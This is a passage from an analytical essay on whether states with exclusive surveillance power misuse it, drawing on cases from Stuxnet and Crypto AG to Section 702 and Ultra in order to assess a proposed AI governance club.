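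Stuxnet is a clearer case of intelligence collection leading to destruction. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it did no harm on most machines it reached. When it found the particular industrial controllers used at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. A widely cited estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, is that Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges around that time.

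The designers needed to know exactly how the plant's equipment was arranged. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012, from interviews with officials, that the United States and Israel had first planted a program that mapped the controllers and sent back the map. Neither government has formally acknowledged the operation. If Sanger's account is right, the operation depended on this intelligence, because the designers could not have targeted the equipment without the map.

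Military planners call this first stage operational preparation of the environment. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate, observes that this stage is hard to distinguish from espionage. An article in CIA's *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage* similarly concedes that defenders can never be sure what an intruder intends. A technician at Natanz who had found the mapping program would have been as unsure of the intruder's intent as the one in Belmar.

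Valeriano and Jensen warn against treating Stuxnet as typical, and they are right that such attacks are uncommon. The United States also tried to disrupt North Korea's missile tests by hacking, but failed to halt the programme. Still, the wording of D2 does not cover Stuxnet, which was neither coercion nor conquest. The attackers made no demand and took no territory, and the attack worked best while Iranian engineers blamed their own machines. A defender can therefore list Stuxnet as consistent with the premise even though it wrecked Iranian centrifuges, so a fair test of the record has to include sabotage.

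### The company that sold bad locks

For about half a century, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company with a reputation for neutrality. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. The machines' encryption looked secure, but American and German codebreakers could break it. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

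The secret came out fully in February 2020, when The Washington Post published *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020). Miller had obtained a secret CIA history of the operation, and the German broadcaster ZDF had a similar account from the BND, according to an interview with him on the public radio station KACU. Kornbluh (2020) of the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, points out that more than 100 countries had bought the rigged machines. India, Pakistan, Iran and many Latin American governments were among them. The Soviet Union and China never bought any, so the rigged machines mostly exposed countries that could not build good ciphers of their own, including friendly ones.

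This is about as pure a case of exclusive capability without an outside check as history offers. What did the holders do with it?

Miller connects the machines to several episodes. During the Camp David talks of 1978, the NSA read the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo while his American hosts were mediating between him and Israel. In 1982 the United States passed intelligence about Argentina to Britain during the Falklands War. In 1986 Ronald Reagan cited intercepted Libyan messages as proof that Libya had ordered the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, and American aircraft bombed Libya. Intelligence contributed to force in the last two cases, but it did so by helping Britain fight a war that Argentina had begun, and by providing grounds for a reprisal against Libya that the United States already had the aircraft to carry out.

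No published account describes an American official telling a customer that Washington had read its cables and wanted something in return for silence. That record is impressive for a capability held so long against so many customers, and it may be the defender's best single case. It still involves another kind of abuse, because two governments secretly sold customers who were paying for secrecy a product that let those governments read their messages.

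The sources should be read with some caution, because agencies that write their own histories tend to record triumphs, and an officer is unlikely to celebrate blackmail in one. Kornbluh asks how American policymakers acted on the intelligence they read, including evidence of human rights violations, a question that can be answered only partly from the published record. Camp David shows why such use is hard to trace, since a mediator who knows a guest's instructions can steer the talks without making a threat that historians could find.

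### A bug in the cabinet room

When Timor-Leste became independent in May 2002, it was one of the poorest countries in Asia, and its main hope of income was the oil and gas under the sea between it and Australia. Two months earlier, Australia had withdrawn sea boundary disputes from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Timor-Leste could not take it to court over the boundary. According to a leaked transcript, Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, told the Timorese prime minister in November 2002 that the gas could stay where it was for decades.

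According to a former officer of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, known publicly only as Witness K, the service's officers planted listening devices in Timor-Leste's government offices in Dili in 2004, using an Australian aid project to renovate the building as cover. Australia has never confirmed this. At the time, the two governments were negotiating over Greater Sunrise, a large gas field that lies much closer to Timor-Leste than to Australia. The treaty they signed in 2006 split the field's revenue equally and put off any claim about the boundary for fifty years.

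After learning of the bugging, Timor-Leste asked a tribunal in The Hague in 2013 to declare the treaty void on the grounds that Australia had not negotiated in good faith. That December, Australian security officers raided the Canberra office of Timor-Leste's lawyer, Bernard Collaery, and took documents about the case. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and to stop interfering with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Timor-Leste then started a compulsory conciliation under the law of the sea, which Australia tried and failed to stop. In 2018 the two countries signed a new treaty that put the boundary mostly midway between them and gave Timor-Leste at least 70 per cent of the revenue from Greater Sunrise. Australia prosecuted Witness K and Collaery. Witness K received a suspended sentence, and a new government dropped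 the case against Collaery in 2022.

It is impossible to say how much the bug helped Australia. Timor-Leste needed money urgently and had little to bargain with, so Australia might have got similar terms without listening. The pressure was open and came from Australia's ability to wait and its withdrawal from the court. The bug could have helped Australia judge how hard to push, so intelligence probably assisted coercion here without being the means of it.

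None of the three datasets would contain the Timor-Leste case, because it was not a cyber operation, an attempted coup or an election campaign. Nor would they contain the American plan, leaked in 2003, to eavesdrop on members of the Security Council before a vote on Iraq. Using stolen briefs in negotiations may be the most common way intelligence harms other states, but nobody has counted how often it happens, and Timor-Leste found out about its own case only because an insider talked.

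### Caracas and Tehran

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the same day that intelligence agencies had spent months learning where Maduro lived, how he travelled, what he ate and what pets he kept. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a small CIA team had been in the country since August and that the agency had an informant close to Maduro.

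Eight weeks later, Israeli and American strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The New York Times reported that the CIA had followed his movements for months and had told Israel of a meeting of senior officials on the morning of the attack. The report relied on unnamed officials, who had good reason to flatter their agencies after a successful operation. But the broad point hardly depends on their account, since nobody can seize or kill a guarded leader without knowing where he is.

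In both cases intelligence enabled the act but did not supply the motive, since both governments had quarrelled openly with Washington for decades. It changed what limited force could achieve, because removing a head of state would otherwise have required something closer to an invasion. These two cases are a bigger problem for D2 than the Cold War plots are, because patient surveillance was central to them.

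### What secrecy hides

Secrecy distorts all the counts, though not in the same way. Valeriano and Jensen say that for every cyber operation they know about there are surely countless others they don't. Their data also includes American operations only where someone has publicly attributed them, and American agencies contributed to the latest version. The researchers admit they can't remove the resulting bias. The total also depends on judgment. The published article on the latest version, *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023), gives 429 incidents instead of the 433 first announced.

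Levin accepted a covert case only if he had an official admission, government documents, research based on them, or an account from a reliable participant or an exceptionally well-sourced journalist. He studied the United States and the Soviet Union partly because their secrets had leaked. Congress had investigated the CIA, and a disgruntled KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, had smuggled out twelve years' worth of notes. No comparable material exists for China, Britain or France. A state may therefore look innocent in such data only because its records have stayed secret.

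The errors in the record push in different directions and can't be assumed to cancel out. Undetected spying makes misuse look more common than it is, because the harmless operations are missing from the total. Unreported blackmail makes misuse look rarer, and successful blackmail is especially likely to go unreported, because a minister who has given in wants to hide it as much as the blackmailer does. Coups and wrecked centrifuges are harder to hide, so the historical record is probably most complete for sabotage and attempted overthrow, and least complete for the private threats that critics of AI clubs often have in mind.

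### Rare per secret, frequent per decade

If we accept O'Rourke's count of 64 attempts as it stands, there were about 1.5 a year over roughly 42 years. Whether that is rare depends on the denominator used.

The defender compares the number of American attempts to overthrow governments with the amount of American spying. Nobody has published a figure for how many collection operations the United States ran during the Cold War. If it ran only a thousand a year, which is surely far too low, it tried to overthrow a government about once for every 650 operations. If it ran a hundred thousand a year, the ratio would be one in 65,000. On this measure, D2 is plainly true.

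If the unit is the holder of the intelligence, here the United States, some serious interference in each decade was close to certain. It averaged 1.5 attempts a year, or fifteen a decade. If attempts had come at random at that rate, the chance of a decade with none would have been less than one in a million. Real attempts came in bursts, so this calculation is only rough, but the United States did launch sixteen in the last decade of the Cold War, after thirty years of mostly discouraging results. Its 81 election interventions over 55 years average the same yearly rate.

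A third way to measure the rate is per outsider. The United Nations had 57 members at the end of 1947 and 159 in 1989, or about 115 on average, which makes roughly 4,800 country-years. The 64 attempts therefore come to 1.3 per cent per country per year. Over ten years, a country at average risk had about a one-in-eight chance of being a target, but few countries were at average risk. O'Rourke finds that Washington acted only where a chronic disagreement existed and an alternative leader was available. Canada's risk was therefore close to zero, while Belmar's could have been far higher if it had a stubborn president and an ambitious general.

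For judging an AI club, misuse is better measured per holder and per outsider than per item collected. A government deciding whether to accept such a club wants to know whether the club will ever use its advantage against someone, and how likely the government itself is to be the target. The proportion of the club's queries that are harmless doesn't matter to it. Dividing by the volume of collection would also let a holder halve its apparent rate of misuse by reading twice as many letters, and a club with AI to do the reading could improve its record enormously without behaving any better.

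A defender can still fairly reply that most of the 64 attempts did not depend on surveillance that others couldn't match. A critic of exclusive surveillance should count only the acts it made possible, which are far fewer. Natanz is one, and Caracas and Tehran probably are too. These three well-known cases occurred within twenty years, and all involved the United States, two of them with Israel. People remember them because they were dramatic, so they are neither a complete count nor a random sample. But they are enough to reject the idea that a state with exclusive surveillance uses it only to gather information.

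Both rates are based on very few governments. The Cold War counts are almost entirely about two superpowers, and 64 attempts by one government are not 64 independent observations of how governments behave. A club of several states might be more restrained, because one member could refuse to take part, or less restrained, because each member could leave the coercion to another. Applying the American rate to such a club assumes that it would make decisions as the US government did.

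## What did states do when a rule forbade the spying?

The defender's premise D4 is that states behave differently once they have accepted a rule. This can be tested in cases where governments accepted limits on their spying, by treaty, statute or public promise, but could still break them in secret. Most of the cases that outsiders can study involve the United States.

### Six delegations in New York

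The United Nations has its headquarters in Manhattan, and its host, the United States, is the state best equipped to bug it. A 1946 convention, which the United States joined in 1970, makes the UN's premises inviolable and protects delegates' papers. A 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States gives resident delegates the same privileges as ambassadors. Neither text mentions wiretaps, but correspondence hardly seems inviolable if the host can read it.

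In early 2003 the United States and Britain wanted the Security Council to authorise an invasion of Iraq, but six of its members were undecided. Democracy Now! listed them as Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. The Nation's *Remember When NSA Surveillance Was Used to Help Launch the Iraq War?* quotes a 31 January email in which Frank Koza, an NSA manager, told colleagues that the agency was mounting a "surge" against Council members other than the United States and Britain. According to Mail & Guardian's *US dirty tricks to win vote on Iraq war* (2003), the email also went to a friendly foreign intelligence agency with a request for help, and the operation covered delegates' home and office telephones as well as their emails.

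The plan became public because Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, leaked the email. The Observer published it 18 days before the invasion, and British prosecutors dropped the charges against her 51 weeks after publication (Common Dreams, 2005). No American official is known to have suffered for the plan. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said "this sort of thing goes with the territory", but the reporters who broke the story told Democracy Now! that delegations were furious in private.

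Koza's email proves that he asked for the surveillance, but it doesn't show whether the surveillance produced anything. Mexico's ambassador at the time, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, said a year later that the six had met privately to work on a compromise, and that American diplomats telephoned the next morning to object to it. If he was right, the eavesdropping helped Washington stop a proposal it disliked. The eavesdropping did not win the vote, since the United States and Britain withdrew their resolution and invaded without it.

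Bush administration officials reportedly disagreed about the operation beforehand, and some warned of serious consequences if anyone discovered it. That warning was about getting caught, and no account of the disagreement mentions the convention. Exposure of the operation apparently did not end such surveillance. In April 2023, leaked Pentagon documents indicated that the United States had listened to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. The UN formally told Washington that such surveillance was inconsistent with US obligations.

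### Inspectors with a second employer

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had to admit the inspectors, but only for disarmament. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Many of UNSCOM's inspectors were experts on loan from governments, so it was unclear from the start how that rule applied to them.

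Iraq's security services hid evidence of the weapons, so the inspectors had a good reason to listen to their radios. But the same services protected Saddam Hussein, whom Washington wanted to overthrow. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that for nearly three years the United States intermittently monitored the services' coded traffic with equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. Confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told Gellman (1999) of The Washington Post that Annan had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence that the inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the regime. American officials replied that any intelligence they received was a by-product of the inspections, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999).

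That defence became harder to sustain in March, when another report by Gellman (1999) described an operation that UNSCOM had neither authorised nor benefited from. American services had placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. They had rigged the equipment, installed in 1996, that transmitted pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. A White House spokesman, David Leavy, insisted that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known about the operation, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

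The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. The Arms Control Association thought the first reports of spying might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. A UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's resolutions. The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a body that employed its own inspectors, but Iraq did not let them in until November 2002.

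Nobody punished the United States for this, but it did lose the inspections it wanted in Iraq. It is unclear how much the spying contributed, because Saddam Hussein had plenty of other reasons to keep inspectors out. He had accused them of espionage for years, and the reports showed that he was partly right. The proposed AI inspections would create the same temptation to spy, because inspectors have to see things that spies would like to see.

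### Partners who mostly leave each other alone

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share signals intelligence as the Five Eyes, the nearest thing to an existing club with an exclusive capability. Britain and the United States signed the founding agreement in 1946 and released it in 2010. It commits the parties to exchange what they collect from foreign communications, and defines a foreign country as any country except the United States and those of the British Empire and Commonwealth.

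The members did not quite promise in the agreement's text not to spy on one another, though many people infer that they did. According to a 2005 draft NSA directive that Snowden leaked, the agreement had grown to include a common understanding that neither government would target the other's citizens, but each reserved the right to do so when its own interests required it. The draft would have allowed the NSA to target people in partner countries without telling the partner, even after the partner had refused permission. Nobody has shown that the agency adopted or used this procedure. Obama said in February 2014 that "there's no country where we have a no-spy agreement".

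There is little evidence that members spied on each other. Mike Frost, a former officer of Canada's signals intelligence agency, claimed that the agency had eavesdropped on two British ministers in 1983 at Margaret Thatcher's request, but no government has confirmed this. In 2015 the Globe and Mail reported on a leaked NSA presentation that named a Canadian bank and a Canadian telephone company among businesses whose private networks the NSA seemed to be mapping. That suggests the NSA was interested in the networks, but mapping them is far from reading the Canadian cabinet's messages.

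If the members do leave each other's governments alone, it may be because they have little to gain from spying. A partner can usually get what it wants by asking, and spying would risk a flow of intelligence worth far more than anything it might steal. So the case is weak evidence of how a state behaves when a rule keeps it from something it badly wants, and even weaker evidence of how members treat outsiders. In Koza's email, one member asks another to help it spy on six countries that had no part in the arrangement.

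### The pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The pledge restricted only the purpose of spying, so a Chinese hacker could still copy the plans of an American warplane for China's air force, but not the design of a solar panel for a manufacturer.

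The best public measurement came nine months later in *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American network security company FireEye. The company had followed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Since early 2013 it had counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups, 182 of them on American networks, and the monthly number had fallen steeply. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches were down 90 per cent in two years, and quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word.

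However, the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the September 2015 pledge, so the pledge can't explain it. There was a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

Penalties and threats came first. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking, the first such charges against any foreign state's personnel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and a week before Xi arrived he said publicly that the United States was preparing measures against China. FireEye attributes the change partly to American pressure, but also to years of public exposure and to Xi's own reforms, which brought military hackers under central control and cracked down on officers who used state resources for private ends. The timing fits all three explanations,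 so it is impossible to say how much the pressure achieved by itself.

How far Chinese hacking fell is also uncertain. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) compared the 13 groups active after the pledge with the 60 to 70 that FireEye had tracked in 2013. But the 13 include only groups that broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. Others were active in Russia and the rest of Asia, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. FireEye could see only what its customers and investigations revealed, so it would have counted fewer hackers if they had become more careful. It also could not always tell whether a theft served military or commercial purposes. For example, one group collected navigation software from an American company between August 2015 and March 2016, and such software is useful to both a navy and a carmaker.

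The apparent compliance did not last. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three people at a security company in Guangzhou with stealing commercial files, including some taken from the navigation company Trimble a few months after the pledge, but did not accuse the Chinese government. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he acknowledged that the number of attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015. In December 2018 the United States charged two men with a long campaign against technology companies and the firms that ran their networks, this time linking the men to China's Ministry of State Security. Britain joined the United States in saying that China had broken its commitments, which Beijing denied.

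By then Washington was in a trade war and citing Chinese theft as part of its case for tariffs, so American officials had a motive to find breaches. China also had less to lose by committing them, because the United States was already imposing costs on it. Joyce's concession makes the finding more believable, since an official who only wanted to support the tariffs would have had no reason to concede the point.

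### Searching for Americans

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a domestic rule, but it left a far better record than any agreement between states. It lets American agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. The target must not be a "US person", which covers citizens, permanent residents and some companies and associations. The agencies must also reasonably believe that the target is abroad and expect to learn foreign intelligence. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). A special court of eleven federal judges approves the categories and procedures once a year, but not the individual targets.

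When an American writes to a target, their messages end up in the collected data. A query on a US person searches that data for something linked to an American, such as a name, telephone number or email address. It collects nothing new and needs no warrant, but the searcher must have specific grounds to expect that it will find foreign intelligence. The FBI had more reason than the other agencies to look for Americans because it also investigates crimes at home. However, it receives data only on targets relevant to its own national security investigations, which were about 3 per cent of all targets in 2025.

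In an opinion made public in 2023, the FISA court reported that the FBI had made up to 278,000 improper searches. Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* describes analysts who did not know exactly what they were looking for or could not clearly explain why they were looking. They had searched for people involved in the protests after George Floyd's death, people allegedly tied to the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. These searches were abuse in the sense that they broke the holder's own rules, and no foreign state was the victim.

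The FBI began changing its systems in 2021. Until then, a search could include Section 702 data by default, so an agent might search it unintentionally. Afterwards, agents had to choose to include it, and lawyers had to approve large batches of searches. In April 2024, Congress wrote these and other requirements into law, including a written reason for each search of an American, prior approval by a supervisor or lawyer, and a Justice Department audit of every such search. The number of searches fell from 2,964,643 in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023, according to The Record. ODNI reports 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025.

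Those totals include both proper and improper searches, and a large part of the 2021 figure came from a single effort to find the victims of foreign hackers. Still, ODNI plausibly attributes the low recent numbers mainly to the new controls and to agents' caution in applying them.

The recent numbers may also be too low. In March 2026 the court faulted search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, reasons and records the law required, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on reporting by Wired and The New York Times. Laperruque (2026), a critic of the programme, points out in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that filtered searches therefore escaped the audits and the yearly count. The ruling is still secret, so nobody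 outside government can tell how many of these searches there were. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing against the ruling.

Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet crediting the FBI with 98.9 per cent compliance. A rate based on logged searches leaves out any that nobody logged. The Justice Department's inspector general had put compliance at 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025, but found the FBI's auditing office short of staff and would not say that the problems were entirely in the past. The 2024 law gave the government 180 days to release the ruling or a summary. That deadline passed on 13 September 2026, and in late October two senators complained that the administration was hiding the ruling until it could get the law renewed.

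Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continued because the court approves it a year at a time, and each approval stays in force even if the law lapses (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The current approvals run until 17 March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). He and other senior officials were urging Republicans to renew the law before January, when a Democratic Congress would probably demand stricter warrant requirements (Mother Jones, *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance*, 2026).

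### What changed behaviour

The cases differ in who could notice a breach and what the spies stood to lose.

| Rule | Who could notice a breach | What the spies stood to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN privileges | Insiders willing to leak | Reputation | No visible restraint |
| UNSCOM's mandate | UN officials, for part of it | Reputation, access for inspectors | About three years of eavesdropping |
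| Five Eyes understandings | Insiders willing to leak | Partners' intelligence | Spying on each other apparently rare |
| US-China pledge | Victims and security companies | Trade and money, through sanctions | Decline before the pledge, theft again later |
| Section 702 search rules | Auditors and a court | Legal authority to search | Sharp decline after new controls, with some searches uncounted |

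Accepting a rule did not visibly change conduct by itself in any of these cases. The FBI case is the closest to an experiment, because agents already needed a proper reason to search for an American before 2021. The FBI then changed its software, approvals and auditing, and the number of searches fell by 96 per cent in a year. But much of the earlier misuse was careless, and carelessness is easier to correct than deliberate policy. Leaving a box unticked by default prevents misuse by agents who would forget to untick it, but a similar change would not stop a government that spies to win six votes for a war.

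Detection and penalties are harder to separate. Outsiders who could detect little could also punish little, and Washington and Beijing were the only pair of governments with both good detection and serious penalties to threaten. The two probably go together because nobody can punish a breach without knowing about it. The UNSCOM case suggests that discovering a breach late achieves little, even when the discovery is embarrassing.

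The rules had some effect. Britain and the United States could cite China's 2015 pledge against it in 2018, and the court could call 278,000 searches improper only because it had a standard to compare them with. In February 2025 the court refused to approve a new category of targets, for drug trafficking, until the agencies had tightened their procedures, and it approved the category in April. Rules seem to work by giving a checker something to enforce, and D4 is defensible only if it is restricted to rules that a checker can enforce.

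For a country outside an AI club, even the court's record is only partly encouraging. The judges are independent of the FBI but not of the United States, so Belmar wouldn't consider them an outside check. The scandal was about searches for Americans, who can vote. Foreign targets gained some protection too, from an October 2022 executive order that lets people in qualifying countries complain about American surveillance to an independent body whose decisions bind the agencies. But the order followed a 2020 ruling by the European Union's highest court that struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to American companies. The EU could threaten a large amount of business, which Belmar presumably can't.

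### The breaches nobody found

A defender can object that these cases were chosen because someone broke a rule, and that newspapers don't report when a spy agency keeps one. Australia and Indonesia may both have kept their 2014 understanding, since no breach has become public, and there could be dozens of others like it. A critic can object just as fairly that the cases include only breaches that were detected. The Security Council case is known only because Gun, a translator, happened to receive an email and leaked it.

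Both objections are sound, so these cases can't show how often states break rules about spying. Comparing one actor before and after a change avoids part of the problem, because the actor was notorious in both periods. FireEye's monthly figures and the FBI's yearly ones are therefore more useful than another leaked memo. But the comparison works only if the activity was recorded equally well in both periods, which is doubtful for both sets of figures. Chinese hackers may have become harder to detect, and the FBI's filtered searches went unrecorded.

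A clean record is stronger evidence of honesty when breaches are more likely to be exposed. If a state broke its promise every year, with a one-in-ten chance of exposure each time, it would still go ten years undetected about 35 per cent of the time. A clean decade would therefore only about triple the odds that the state was honest rather than constantly cheating. If the yearly chance of exposure were one in fifty, a constant cheat would go undetected for ten years 82 per cent of the time, and Belmar would learn almost nothing from the clean record.

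## What held intelligence powers back?

As far as anyone can tell, governments that could read other countries' secrets used them as threats less often than they could have. There are at least seven possible reasons: fear of exposing a source, the short life of most access, the limited power of information to coerce, staff who refuse or leak, law and oversight, the norm against misuse, and fear of retaliation by rivals. Several usually operated at once, so no case isolates one of them, though a few come close.

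### The cost of using a secret

Suppose Arden reads the cables of Belmar's foreign ministry and learns something useful. If it acts on what it knows, Belmar may work out how Arden knew and change its ciphers. Acting therefore pays only if

B > p × V

where B is the benefit of acting, p is the chance that acting exposes the source, and V is the value of keeping the source. Take some invented numbers: B = 10, p = 0.3 and V = 50. The expected cost is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is more than 10, so Arden stays silent. It would act if it could get p below 0.2, perhaps by planting a false explanation of how it knew.

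The risk of exposure depends heavily on how Arden uses the secret. If Arden makes a threat, Belmar learns that someone has read its cables, so p is close to 1 and B would have to exceed about 50. A negotiator who only makes shrewder offers reveals almost nothing. If p is 0.02, the expected loss is only 1, and using the secret is well worth it. Fear of exposure should therefore deter blackmail much more than the quiet use that Timor-Leste complained about.

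A source can also die for reasons that have nothing to do with its use, so p should include only the extra risk from acting. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, build this into a model of hacking. They define persistence as the chance that a means of access will still work a year later if its holder leaves it alone, and stealth as the chance that it will still work if the holder uses it. Using it today brings B plus the later value of whatever access survives, while waiting brings only the later value. Use therefore pays when

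B > w × (persistence − stealth) × V

where w is a discount for the future. They set w at 0.9, so a gain next year counts for 90 per cent of the same gain now. The gap between persistence and stealth does the work of p.

### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, secretly offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War, and promised support for reconquering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers in an Admiralty office called Room 40 intercepted the telegram. Britain badly wanted America in the war, so B was enormous, but so was V, because Room 40 was also reading German naval signals. Disclosure also risked embarrassing Britain, because the Americans had let Germany send messages over their diplomatic cable, and Britain had found the telegram by reading American traffic.

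Britain held the Zimmermann telegram for more than two weeks, hoping that German submarine attacks would bring America into the war without it, according to an NSA history, *The Zimmermann Telegram*. During that time William Hall, the head of naval intelligence, arranged a cover story. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the telegram to Mexico City in an older code, and a British contact obtained that copy from the telegraph office there. It had a different date and heading, so publishing it would suggest that the leak had happened in Mexico. The British were prepared to "sacrifice" the older code, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*. Hall had therefore made it less likely that Britain's codebreaking would be exposed and reduced what Britain would lose if it was.

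Britain gave the telegram to the American ambassador in late February, newspapers printed it on 1 March, and the United States declared war on 6 April. In a report dated 4 April, German investigators blamed a traitor. They thought codebreakers would have left gaps in the text, and the published version had none, even in names such as Arizona. They also found that the German embassy in Washington had not changed the combination of its code cabinet since 1902.

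Britain's delay and its cover story are good evidence that it weighed the risk to its source. But the restraint lasted only until Hall had a plausible lie, and Britain then used the secret to help bring a great power into a war. (The NSA history thinks America would probably have joined eventually anyway.)

### Rules for Enigma

By the Second World War the British had turned this caution into written rules. Germany enciphered much of its military radio traffic on Enigma machines, and the Allies gave the name Ultra to the intelligence they got by breaking Enigma and other high-grade ciphers. In June 1943 the American War Department accepted Britain's regulations for handling Ultra (War Department 1943). Under these rules, a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source. Commanders could attack a specific target revealed by Ultra only after air or land reconnaissance,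 and briefing officers could tell pilots only what such reconnaissance might have found. Recipients had to burn the messages after acting on them.

The Allies needed these rules because B and V fell to different people. A commander in the Mediterranean who sank one more convoy got the credit, but losing Ultra would have hurt every front. The Allies therefore assigned someone at headquarters to protect V. According to an army report in the NSA's records, 28 officers, many of them lawyers in civilian life, advised generals at American commands in Europe on using Ultra without endangering it.

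The Allies did not always follow the rules. In a May 1943 order, *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources*, Allied Force Headquarters complained that the Allies were still giving away information that could only have come from intercepted signals. The complaint was about simpler codes, which Germany already knew the Allies were intercepting. The purpose of the rules was to let the Allies go on sinking ships, and they did not make the Allies less violent.

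Politicians have been more careless than generals about protecting their sources. In May 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read deciphered Soviet telegrams aloud in the House of Commons to justify a police raid on a Soviet trading company in London. Moscow then switched its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, which are practically unbreakable when used properly, and Britain lost a valuable source. In the same year Room 40's old decrypts surfaced in a lawsuit against Germany. According to the NSA (1960), within weeks the German army and foreign ministry began urgent work on better ciphers, including a stronger Enigma. This account may overstate the lawsuit's effect, since the German navy had already begun using Enigma machines.

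### Access that spoils

Even when nobody blunders, access seldom lasts, because targets replace cipher machines and patch software. Whether this makes an agency careful depends on what ends the access. An agency has a reason to save a software flaw for an occasion that matters if the flaw will survive for years unless someone exploits it, but not if the target will probably fix it soon anyway.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the point with a yearly roll of a die. The number rolled is the gain from using the access that year, and using it halves its chance of surviving. The best policy is to use the access on any roll if it has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving unused, but to wait for a four, five or six if it is certain to survive unused. They think Stuxnet was close to the first case, because it relied on four previously unknown flaws and the attackers could not count on all of them staying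 open. Other access lasts longer. They cite a study of two popular browsers in which other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws over three years.

Open forms of pressure can also lose their force once used. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped exporting rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. Japan released the captain within three days. Importing countries then invested in other suppliers, and Axelrod and Iliev argue that China should have saved the threat for a more important dispute. Their argument looks weaker now, because China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during its trade dispute with the United States, and its customers still had few alternatives. Perishability is therefore an unreliable restraint, since it can lead a holder to act sooner as easily as to wait, and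 some forms of leverage still work after they have been used.

### What a secret can force

Most stolen secrets could not force a government to do anything. A cable about fishing quotas, for example, would embarrass nobody. Even a damaging secret works as a threat only while it stays secret, and the victim can't be sure the blackmailer won't make more demands later. The Zimmermann telegram was valuable because it persuaded Americans, and nobody tried to use it to extract anything from Berlin. Only a small share of hacking operations won a concession, which weakly supports this explanation.

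Individuals are easier to coerce than governments. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King recordings from its hidden microphones, with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. In September 2014, 43 veterans of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, publicly refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. Some told reporters that the unit collected facts about people's health and sexuality that could be used to pressure them into informing. The Israeli army said it had no record of the abuses they described.

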